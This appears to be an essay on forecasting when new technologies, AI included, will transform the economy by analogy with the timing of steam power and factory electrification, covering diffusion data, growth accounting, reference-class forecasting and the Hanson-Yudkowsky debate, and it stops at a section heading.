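# Forecasting the timing of new technologies from the pace of the industrial revolution

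## What the industrial revolution was and how long it took

The industrial revolution was the shift, first in Britain and later in much of the world, from making goods by hand, with help from animals, wind and running water, to making them in factories with coal-powered machines. Historians usually date it to about 1760–1830. Cotton manufacturing changed most. It had struggled to survive beforehand, but by the 1830s it was Britain's most important manufacturing industry. *The Industrial Revolution* (Merchants and Mechanics, 2018) attributes this rise almost entirely to machinery. The revolution came from several inventions that depended on one another. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, but engineers could build the engines only once they had machines that bored accurate cylinders. Those machines needed iron parts in place of wooden ones, and iron was plentiful because coke, which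 is made from coal, had replaced charcoal as the fuel for making it.

Forecasters keep coming back to this episode. If steam power took decades to alter the economy, the reasoning goes, then the next technology of comparable importance will take decades too. (A rival reading treats the same history as a precedent for faster growth.) Either way the forecaster needs to know how long the industrial revolution took, and there is no single answer, because the word "pace" runs together four intervals:

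- from the idea of a device to one that works;
- from the first working device to a good one, meaning one cheap and reliable enough for ordinary buyers;
- from the first user to most of those who could use it, which economists call diffusion;
- from wide use to a visible effect on national output.

These intervals overlap and have different causes. Someone who says that steam "took a century" may have added up several of them or picked one without saying which.

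### From mine pump to factory engine

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the resulting partial vacuum. It is hard to say how long people had been thinking about such a machine, because ideas leave less evidence than engines do, but the gap between idea and device is easier to date for the engine's later uses. Roots of Progress (2024), a newsletter on the history of technology, describes an imaginary observer in 1712 who correctly concludes that engines will one day power factories, ships and carriages. The observer would have to wait more than fifty years for engines to become common in factories and about a hundred for the first steamships and locomotives. The locomotive was delayed by technical limits, not by reluctant buyers. Even the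 much better engine that James Watt designed later in the century was too heavy to move itself, and a steam vehicle was impossible before high-pressure steam.

The factory engine came sooner, and *The Steam Revolution* (2021) gives three causes: better fuel economy, the cotton industry's rapidly growing demand for power, and a new kind of engine that could turn a wheel. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a grindstone or a saw. For a time, the best way to run a mill by steam was to pump water back upstream and let it flow over a water wheel again.

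Watt first reduced the engine's fuel use. A Newcomen engine wasted energy because each stroke heated the cylinder with steam and then chilled it with water. In a design he patented in 1769, Watt condensed the steam in a separate chamber so that the cylinder could stay hot. The engineer John Smeaton measured how much coal each type of engine burned to supply one horsepower for an hour. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that a Watt engine burned 8.8 pounds, half as much as Smeaton's own best Newcomen-type engine. By 1783, according to Saylor Academy's *Steam Power during the Industrial Revolution*, Watt also had an engine that drove rotating machinery directly, with a flywheel and a governor to keep it steady.

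High-pressure steam took much longer. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, traces it to Arthur Woolf's engines in early nineteenth-century Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that tin mines would pay for engines that burned less of it. Textile mills could not use such engines profitably until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s, and the largest effort came after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why high pressure worked. Crafts gives coal consumption, in pounds per horsepower per hour, as about 30 for the engines before Watt, 12.5 for Watt's, 5 for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 for those of the early twentieth. (He prints the unit as pounds per horsepower per year, evidently a slip.) Smeaton's figures are lower, presumably because he compared the best engines of each type rather than typical ones, but in both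 series Watt cut coal consumption by half or more.

It took about 57 years to get from the first working steam engine to a good one if the period ended with Watt's patent, or about 130 years if it ended when an ordinary textile mill could make money with a high-pressure engine. Both endpoints are defensible, and a forecast that relies on one should include the reason for choosing it.

### How the engine spread

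New technologies commonly spread along an S-shaped curve: a few users at first, then a rush, then a long tail of latecomers. The usual formula for it is the logistic,

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where F is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year t, m is the year in which half of them have, and b sets the speed. On this curve new users arrive at a rate of b × F × (1 − F), that is, in proportion both to the users whom others can copy and to the non-users who remain. Going from 10 per cent to 90 per cent takes about 4.4/b years. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* fits S-shaped curves of this general kind to the spread of engines across the British counties.

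The standard figures for the whole country come from the historian J. W. Kanefsky, and Crafts reproduces them. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water | Wind | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
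| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

These shares lie fairly close to a logistic curve with b at about 0.047 a year and a midpoint in the mid-1820s. On that curve, steam took about 94 years, from the late 1770s to the early 1870s, to go from a tenth of this power to nine tenths. The curve doesn't show that water power also grew, nearly doubling between 1800 and 1870. Most of the steam power in those years did new work, and very little of it replaced water wheels. The use of horses also grew at first, because railways carried goods over long distances and carts were still needed for the last few miles.

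Until about 1775, collieries, which needed draining and had fuel at hand, were almost the only large group of steam engine users. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*, finds trivial rates of adoption outside mining and the iron industry before then, and a radical change in the last quarter of the century. By 1800 Watt's firm, Boulton & Watt, had built 496 engines, of which 308 powered mill machinery, 164 worked pumps and 24 served blast furnaces. According to Saylor Academy, most of these engines produced 5 to 10 horsepower, and together they produced about 11,200, roughly a third of the steam power in the table for that year. Seventy years later, mining and cotton still used almost half of all British steam power.

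Steam power spread slowly mostly because of its cost, rather than because mill owners were conservative. By Crafts's figures, a horsepower of steam cost £33.5 a year in a typical mine engine in 1760. In a Lancashire textile mill it cost £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, then £13.4 in 1850, £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The cost was no lower in 1830 than in 1800 even though the Boulton & Watt patent expired in 1800, which *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* notes made engine building far more competitive. Water remained cheaper for many mills. In the United States, too, steam did not become the cheaper source of power for manufacturers in most places until the 1850s. Much of what looks like slow diffusion was therefore slow improvement, with buyers waiting for engines good enough to be worth buying. This matters for any comparison with a technology that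 gets cheaper faster than steam did.

Bottomley (2024) argues in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that Kanefsky's count is too low. Kanefsky relied partly on the Factory Returns, government reports that covered only textile mills until 1860 and missed many engines afterwards. Bottomley used makers' registers, newspapers, tax rates and trade directories to list every stationary engine he could trace in one county, Suffolk. For 1850 the Returns list three engines there with a total of 17 horsepower, while Bottomley found 66 with a total of 697. For 1870 the Returns list 1,792 horsepower in use, and he found 5,186. Extending the Suffolk results to the whole United Kingdom, he estimates steam capacity in 1870 at about 3.3 million horsepower, about 60 per cent above Kanefsky's estimate. Bottomley recognises that one farming county is limited evidence for a national figure,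 but he chose cautious assumptions throughout. The Returns were also probably less complete elsewhere, because the inspector in Suffolk seems to have been unusually diligent.

In Bottomley's chronology, Suffolk had no steam engines in the eighteenth century and only 16 documented ones in 1837. After that, its steam power doubled every six or seven years until at least 1870, compared with about every eleven years for the whole country in 1830–70, on Kanefsky's figures. This growth began before high-pressure engines were widely used in industry, and Bottomley connects it with better coastal shipping, which lowered the price of coal. So Suffolk adopted steam quickly once it was profitable there. The national curve spans 94 years partly because it combines places and industries that started at very different dates.

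### When steam shows up in the growth figures

Economists call steam a general purpose technology: one that has much room for improvement at the start, comes to serve many industries, and prompts further inventions in them. Electricity and computing are the other standard examples. To see when such a technology affects the whole economy they use growth accounting, which begins from an equation for national output,

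Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, track), L is labour, and α is the weight on capital. What remains is A, total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody observes A directly. Economists find its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each multiplied by the share of national income that goes to it. It is the usual measure of technology's effect, and also a residue that collects every error in the other figures.

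Crafts applied a version of this to steam by adding two amounts. The first is the growth of steam horsepower per worker, multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. In 1850–70 horsepower per worker grew 5.2 per cent a year and the share was 1.2 per cent, so more engines added about 0.06 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. The second is the saving from cheaper steam. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Multiplying the £3.9 difference by the 9.659 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives a saving of £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year. He then made similar estimates for railways, since every early railway ran on steam.

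| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points a year added to the growth of British output per worker.*

Steam added almost nothing to economic growth during the industrial revolution as conventionally dated. At its peak it may have supplied about a third of the growth in output per worker, which was a little over 1 per cent a year in 1831–73 on Crafts's national accounts. The early contribution was small mostly because steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock in 1830, and an input that small cannot raise national growth much even if it is growing fast. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, similarly explains that the first sectors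 to use steam were a small fraction of the economy.

Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years, against about 40 for electricity, which transformed American factories only after their owners had rebuilt them around it. The abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. The two figures are compatible, since 1850–70 is 81 to 101 years after 1769, but the lag depends heavily on the starting date. It is about 140 to 160 years if counted from Newcomen. The first major railway, the Liverpool and Manchester line, opened in 1830, nearly 120 years after Newcomen. It put a much improved steam engine to a new use, and railways reached their own peak within 20 to 40 years. British investors built them so quickly that by 1855 the capital in them equalled 30 per cent of a year's national output.

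These figures leave out spillovers, the gains that steam may have brought to industries without anyone paying for them. Crafts argues that spillovers were negligible before 1850, because the main advances in textile machinery came from inventors who had other sources of power in mind. After 1850 they may have been considerable, for instance where steadier engines let manufacturers build larger plants close together. If so, the true peak was higher than these figures show, but no earlier.

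Bottomley objects that the cost comparisons behind estimates of this kind assume a mill without steam could always have used water or wind at a higher price, and he shows that often it could not. When the town of Bury St Edmunds wanted a water supply in 1858, its advisers reported that the river had too little fall to raise the water, even though the engine the town installed delivered only about 8 horsepower. London's sewage pumping stations needed 2,528 horsepower in 1875, when an above-average water wheel gave 40. Such comparisons cannot value work for which steam had no substitute, which is a good reason to think that Crafts's figures are too low. The examples are weaker evidence that his figures put the peak too late, because they come from the 1840s onwards and Bottomley offers little evidence for the years before 1830. Bottomley's higher count of engines does not move the peak either,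 since simply scaling up the stationary engines' 0.12 for 1850–70 in proportion still gives less than 0.2.

### How fast Britain grew

Steam was only one part of the industrial revolution, so the growth of the whole economy has to be dated separately. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) gives the following averages for England before 1700, Great Britain from 1700 to 1870 and the United Kingdom afterwards.

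| Period | Population (% a year) | Output per head (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1700 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| of which 1650s–1700 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 1800s–1850s | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| 1850s–1870 | 1.54 | 0.58 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Output per head grew faster in the late seventeenth century, before any steam engine, than in any later period in the table up to 1870, so the industrial revolution does not appear as a sudden jump. Earlier spurts came when the population was falling or flat and each person had more land and capital to work with, which cannot go on for long. After 1800, by contrast, output per head rose while the population grew faster than ever, so total output grew by about 2 per cent a year. Broadberry also stresses that Britain had fewer and milder years of decline than other countries. Farming's share of the labour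 force fell from 39 per cent in 1700 to 32 per cent in 1801 and 24 per cent in 1841.

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight-line trends to the annual data, with breaks where the pace seemed to change. They put trend growth in output per head at 0.03 per cent a year before 1663 (leaving aside a jump after the Black Death), 0.84 per cent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 per cent from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 per cent from 1822 to 1913. Output per head takes about 257 years to double at 0.27 per cent a year and about 68 years at 1.03 per cent. On this reading, the clearest break comes near the end of the industrial revolution's conventional dates, not at the beginning.

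Historians once thought the acceleration was much sharper. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates showing this in 1962, and as late as 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that total factor productivity grew by 0.2 per cent a year before 1800, 1.3 per cent in 1800–1830 and 0.8 per cent after that. The revised series that Crafts uses has no such jump, with annual growth of zero in 1760–80, 0.3 per cent in 1780–1831 and 0.75 per cent in 1831–73. Crafts (2019), using better data on output, capital and hours of work, again found that productivity grew much more slowly during the revolution than it had appeared to forty years earlier. His later survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021), describes a gradual acceleration and rejects the old term "take-off". Mokyr reports in *Editor's Introduction* that the downward revision was large enough for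 some historians to want to drop the term "industrial revolution" altogether.

Gregory Clark disagrees. His estimates, which start from incomes where Broadberry's start from output, imply that the English of the industrial revolution were no richer than their ancestors four hundred years earlier. Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* therefore emphasises how abrupt the change was, with efficiency growth rising from close to zero to close to 1 per cent a year, seemingly within fifty years of 1800. The disagreement is partly about data, which remains unresolved, and partly only about what the fifty years are compared with. They are very short next to the history of the species, which is Clark's comparison, but longer than most people's working lives, which is the comparison a forecaster usually has in mind.

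Wage growth came later still. Kishtainy, drawing on Robert Allen's work, notes that real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, and that wages kept up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1840, a worker and a mill owner could reasonably have disagreed about whether the industrial revolution had happened yet.

Other inventions were raising productivity while steam engines were still too expensive for most mills. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) again finds that steam's effect was small and long delayed, but attributes the entire acceleration in output per worker to technological change, including the new machinery that carried it into use. The 80-year lag therefore applies to steam, and a forecaster who treats it as the length of the industrial revolution is mistaken.

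## How the argument from past pace to future timing works

People who conclude from the history of steam that the next technology will need decades seldom write their argument out. Call a technology transformative if its effect on production and ways of living would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The argument is then:

1. Earlier transformative technologies took a certain time to change the economy.
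2. The new technology belongs with them.
3. Whatever slowed them will slow it too.
4. So it will take about as long.

The first premise is a matter of historical record, although the number differs for each interval. The second sorts the new technology into a group. The third is a claim about causes, and forecasters often leave it out. Sovacool (2021), in slides on how long changes of energy source take, quotes a typical example: energy transitions "have been, and will continue to be, inherently prolonged affairs". The only hint of a reason is a remark about large nations that use a lot of energy.

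In the simplest version of the argument, the forecaster assumes that a new technology will take as many years as steam did, without needing a theory of why steam was slow. Crafts found that steam's contribution to British growth peaked about 80 years after Watt's engine, so the forecaster expects the new technology's contribution to peak about 80 years after the invention comparable to Watt's engine.

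A more careful forecaster assumes the same cause of delay but recalculates how long the delay will last. Steam spread slowly mostly because it was expensive, and on Crafts's figures its cost in a Lancashire textile mill halved only about every 30 years between 1830 and 1870. If the cost of a new machine halved every three years, it would fall by the same proportion in about four years instead of forty. Adoption would still take longer than four years if users also had to retrain workers or put up new buildings, because a cheaper machine doesn't make those jobs faster.

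Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend in the delays. Crafts estimates that electricity's lag was about 40 years, half of steam's. The next lag would be 20 years if each is half the previous one, or zero if each is 40 years shorter, and the two observations fit both rules equally well. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) measures a different interval, from breakthrough to first usable product. It was fourteen years for electricity and six each for computing and AI, so it fell once and then stayed the same.

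People combine these versions. Someone who says "steam took 80 years, but things move faster now, so perhaps 30" copies the figure for steam and then adjusts it for a trend that nobody has measured.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Copying the number of years resembles reference class forecasting, a method with good evidence behind it, in which the forecaster finds similar past cases and uses their typical outcome as the prediction. Psychologists call this the outside view, and call forecasting from the details of the present case the inside view. LessWrong's *Outside View* gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, on average, and finished one day before it. People who imagine a task in more detail tend to become more optimistic about it.

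*Reference Class Forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reproduces the method's best-known story, told by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum, and a colleague who knew of other such teams was asked how they had fared from the same stage. About 40 per cent had never finished. The colleague couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven or eight years, and few had kept going for more than ten. He hadn't used this knowledge when thinking about his own team's prospects.

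Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued on a mailing list in 2005 about how similar the past cases have to be. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, held that the method needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning separate draws from one unchanging source. Hanson thought this far too strict. He suggested that even for a supposedly unique event, one could collect earlier predictions of supposedly unique events and see how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposes that class already has a good idea of what it will show. There is also no ready-made list of such predictions, so the forecaster has to decide which to include and will tend to remember the ones that suit the thesis. In Kahneman's story, other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison, so nobody had to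 invent the class.

By that standard, "technologies like steam" is a poor reference class. It has no agreed list of members, and most people who use it know roughly what forecast it will produce.

### The 2008 exchange on analogy and abstraction

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in November 2008, when they debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would suddenly overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts. Hanson started from economic history. Growth had sped up a few times before, notably with farming and industry, and he expected the next speed-up to resemble those.

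Yudkowsky answered that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they could predict each part precisely. For a school curriculum, past results are a better guide than detailed imagining. But he argued that when the underlying causes have changed, past results are a poor guide too, and the forecaster can only reason loosely about the new causes. He called this the "weak inside view". It might suggest that progress should speed up, but it would not give a new doubling time.

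His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that regularity, so in 2008 he was willing to extend the trend to 2015, but not past the arrival of machines that could do the engineering. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares extending the trend past that point to a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas identified in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped doing so to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old trade-off no longer held. Similarly, a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky sees no reason it would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

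Hanson disliked the division into surface analogies and deep causes. He wrote that every comparison leaves out some details, and that a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. A hammer's volume and mass determine how easy it is to carry, while its texture and colour determine whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing the hammer to a mask with the same texture and colour is therefore superficial for someone packing a toolkit but excellent for a decorator. He claimed that the study of economic growth supplies suitable abstractions for the arrival of machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of farming and industry are relevantly similar to it.

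Yudkowsky asked where the abstractions come from. Volume and mass seem sufficient for the toolkit until someone imagines packing a very thin pin ten feet long and sees that shape matters too. People discover this by picturing how the packing works, which is causal reasoning. He added that Hanson's forecast drew a conclusion about one thing from the behaviour of other things, which none of the hammer examples did. Hanson replied that thousands of researchers had tested the growth economists' abstractions over decades, while Yudkowsky had worked out his own and few others had adopted them. Hanson didn't claim much precision for his method, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical series would fail to continue roughly as before.

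Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about where the classes come from. Economists group steam with electricity and computing as general purpose technologies partly because all three had much room for improvement at the start. That criterion already explains why such technologies are slow, so nobody can settle the second premise without taking a position on the third. Hanson's reply also has merit, because even a plausible causal explanation is weak evidence if nobody has checked it against any case.

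Hanson often used history to make causal arguments. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and hoped to use its tools to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson explained that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The steam engine fits this explanation well, because many engineers worked on it between Newcomen's engine and the high-pressure mill engine. Someone who expects a new technology to escape the delay can say which of these insights it won't need, or who will supply them faster.

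### How much a few cases can support

Even if the reference class is right, it is very small. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that the next great change in the economy's growth rate would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth", depending on how one counts, so there are only two to four past cases. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *The Weak Inside View* thought there were many more, and gave the evolution of multicellular life as an example.

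A standard result in statistics shows how little so few cases can establish. Suppose that the new case comes from the same source as n old ones, so that it is equally likely to hold any place when all n + 1 are ranked from fastest to slowest. The chance that it will be faster than all the old cases or slower than all of them is

2 / (n + 1).

With steam, electricity and computing as the old cases, n is 3, and the chance that their range contains the new case is one half. Raising that chance to nine in ten takes 19 old cases.

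The cases are also not a fair sample, which makes the problem worse. Steam, electricity and computing are on the list because they succeeded. Kahneman's colleague counted the teams that gave up. If he had left them out, he would have said "seven to ten years" and missed the 40 per cent chance that the book would never be finished. Similarly, a lag taken only from successful technologies can at best indicate how long a new one will take to transform the economy if it does so at all. Leaving out technologies that are still spreading also makes the typical lag look too short, since the slowest ones haven't finished yet.

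The cases are also not independent. Power stations used steam to drive their generators, and computers run on electricity, so each technology built on an earlier one. Railways ran on steam engines, so a forecaster who counts steam and railways as two cases has partly counted one case twice. Similar lags in three related technologies would therefore be weaker evidence than similar lags in three unrelated ones. A new technology that could use existing networks might also be faster than its predecessors, and their average would not show why.

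People who disagree about the answer can therefore each find a reference class that supports them, a problem known as "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky notes that one could compare self-improving AI with the invention of agriculture, the origin of life, or the panic over the end of the Mayan calendar. He suggests looking for a causal account that fits all the historical growth curves at once, instead of choosing a favourite. This is sound advice, although he concedes that his own account yields only vague, qualitative predictions.

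### Choosing when the clock starts

A forecaster who uses steam as the only precedent, and assumes a new technology will take the same number of years to reach its peak effect on growth, still has to choose a starting date. The period when steam's measured contribution to British growth was highest began in about 1850. That was about 138 years after Newcomen's engine of 1712, 81 years after Watt's patent of 1769, and 50 years after the patent expired in 1800.

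AI also has three possible starting dates. The field got its name at a summer workshop in 1956, a program called AlexNet greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Adding each lag to each date gives nine forecasts of when the peak in AI's contribution to growth will begin.

| Steam's lag | AI from 1956 | AI from 2012 | AI from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 years (from 1712) | 2094 | 2150 | 2160 |
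| 81 years (from 1769) | 2037 | 2093 | 2103 |
| 50 years (from 1800) | 2006 | 2062 | 2072 |

*Arithmetic only: each forecast is the starting date plus the lag.*

The forecasts run from 2006 to 2160, and the earliest has already failed. This 154-year range is longer than any of the lags. It comes entirely from the choice of starting dates, because everything else in the calculation is fixed.

Pairing the dates by stage narrows the range of forecasts. Newcomen with 1956 gives 2094, Watt with 2012 gives 2093, and 1800 with 2022 gives 2072. The first two agree only because the gap between Newcomen and Watt, 57 years, happens to be almost the same as the 56 years between the workshop and AlexNet. Pairing Newcomen with the workshop is also questionable, since mine owners paid for his engine and used it, while the workshop produced nothing that a business could buy. Esposito and Zhang, who count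 from the first usable product, choose 2019, when OpenAI released a text-writing program called GPT-2. Pairing 2019 with Newcomen's engine gives 2157, and pairing it with Watt's rotary engine of 1783, the first steam engine that suited most factories, gives 2086.

Applying even a consistent rule requires judgement. Esposito and Zhang treat Edison's lamp and his Pearl Street power station of 1879–82 as electricity's breakthrough and the Niagara transmission line of 1896 as its first usable product. But Pearl Street supplied electricity to customers. If it counts as the first usable product, the gap after the lamp shrinks from the fourteen years they report to three, and electricity no longer looks slower than computing at this stage.

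Energy researchers have had the same trouble. In one definition from *The history and politics of energy transitions*, a transition lasts from the introduction of a new energy source or engine until it has "a substantial share" of the market. By that definition, steam's transition took 88, 118 or 158 years from Newcomen's engine, depending on whether "substantial" means a fifth, nearly half or nine tenths of the power in Kanefsky's count. Some scholars hold that transitions are always very slow, while others say many have taken about a decade. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, reply to Sovacool that much of this contrast comes from measuring the slow and fast cases differently. The slow ones were changes in whole energy systems, and the fast ones were mostly selected examples of smaller changes.

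A defensible starting date would therefore mark the same stage in both technologies, for the same kind of use and over a comparable area. The forecaster would also choose the date before doing the subtraction, or at least publish the results for alternative dates.

The end point of a forecast needs as much care as the start. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, when people use it in ordinary work, and when it has a measurable effect on society. A prediction of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most paid work as well as people can) by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform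 people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A peak, such as steam's in 1850–70, is an awkward end point because nobody can recognise it until growth has slowed again. A threshold would be easier to check. For example, a forecaster could ask when a new technology will add 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, as steam and railways together first did in 1830–50.

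### Using the argument without a date

The history is still useful to someone who has given up on predicting a date because, among other things, it rules out some bad inferences. By 1800 steam had added almost nothing to British growth, but an economist who concluded from this that steam was unimportant would have been badly wrong. It is no safer to conclude from a new technology's early figures that it is unimportant.

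If steam spread slowly because its power was expensive, then the price of a new technology, compared with whatever it would replace, is a better guide to its progress than the number of years since its invention. A forecaster who doesn't know when the cost will fall can still defend the forecast that adoption should be faster than steam's if the technology becomes cheaper than the existing method and users don't need new buildings.

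Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on how probable they are, and decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if an AI system completes several-week software projects on its own. The lag of two to four decades between the first electric factories and higher productivity across American manufacturing would belong in one of those slower scenarios, but Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will repeat it, partly because suppliers can distribute software almost instantly.

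## Why factories took four decades to benefit from electricity

American manufacturers first ran machines with electric motors in about 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but productivity in their factories did not rise sharply until the 1920s. Historians can explain this delay in more detail than the delay with steam. Electric power was expensive at first, as steam had been, and factory owners also needed new buildings and machine tools, different skills, and a different way of organizing work before they could get the full benefit.

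### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these "line shafts" to shorter shafts, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different layout. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Just turning the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

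The earliest electric factories replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This suited mills that could get cheap power by wire from a dam some miles away, and also small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Large plants had little reason to switch, since a big steam engine was still cheaper to run.

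During the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement they called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 departments. With group drive, a foreman could stop one department without stopping the others, and an architect could place a workshop at any angle to the main building. Coal consumption typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving on coal reduced total costs by less than 1 per cent.

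Finally, some manufacturers put a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while machines that shared a motor rarely peaked together. But owners could now remove the shafts, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and let in daylight through the roof. Buildings could also be lighter because they no longer supported heavy shafting. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that unit drive made it practical to build single-storey plants in which materials moved quickly along a line from one machine to the next.

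In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarised manufacturers' reports to technical societies that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts, and Crocker had no comparison group of similar factories that had kept their shafts. Still, even half that gain would have mattered far more than the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

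### Why owners waited

Most owners waited another two decades, which is surprising given how large the gains were and that engineers knew about them by 1901. The table below shows Devine's figures for the electric share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery alongside David and Wright's figures for total factor productivity in American manufacturing.

| Period | Electric share at end of period | Productivity growth (% a year) |
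|---|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | 25% | 0.7 |
| 1909–19 | 53% | 0.2 |
| 1919–29 | 78% | 5.3 |
| 1929–37 | – | just under 2 |

The electric share had been below 5 per cent in 1899. It rose slightly more in the 1910s than in the 1920s, yet productivity hardly grew in the 1910s. Part of the reason for this mismatch is that the share includes both motors that turned old line shafts and motors on new machine tools. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used which system, but Devine infers from technical debates, machine design and the supply of electricity that unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. Power capacity per unit of capital also rose by about a third in the 1920s, which makes sense if owners were buying a motor for every machine.

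Electricity had to become cheap and easy to buy. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it from utilities for 57 per cent. David and Wright date the turning point to 1914–17, when utilities' charges fell substantially after allowing for inflation. Utilities had built large central stations and linked them into regional networks, helped by political changes that freed them from regulation by individual towns. Machine tools also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

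Many owners also had factories that were still profitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old shaft-driven steam factory costs 100 a year to run. An electric one with the same output costs 80 to run, plus 25 a year to pay for the building and machines, for a total of 105. The owner of the old factory does better to keep it, since the money for it has already been spent. But someone with no factory would also have to pay for a steam one, at perhaps 15 a year, bringing its total to 115, and would choose electricity. Existing owners can therefore be right to wait even when electricity is the better technology. Devine likewise finds that utilities sold electric drive more easily to firms with new buildings than to those that already generated their own power.

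Evidence from outside the main industrial centres supports this explanation. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) concludes that established manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 could not take full advantage of electricity because of their earlier investments in old technology, and that wider adoption also depended on the electrical grid and access to capital. In Japan, many small factories had never installed steam engines, so they had less to write off. David and Wright report that by 1930 Japan's move to electric power was more complete than America's, even though Japan had borrowed all the technology. They also suspect that the First World War held back American investment, so that owners built some factories in the 1920s that they would otherwise have built earlier. If so, part of the four-decade lag was due to the war and has no bearing on how long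 other technologies take.

### David's comparison with computers

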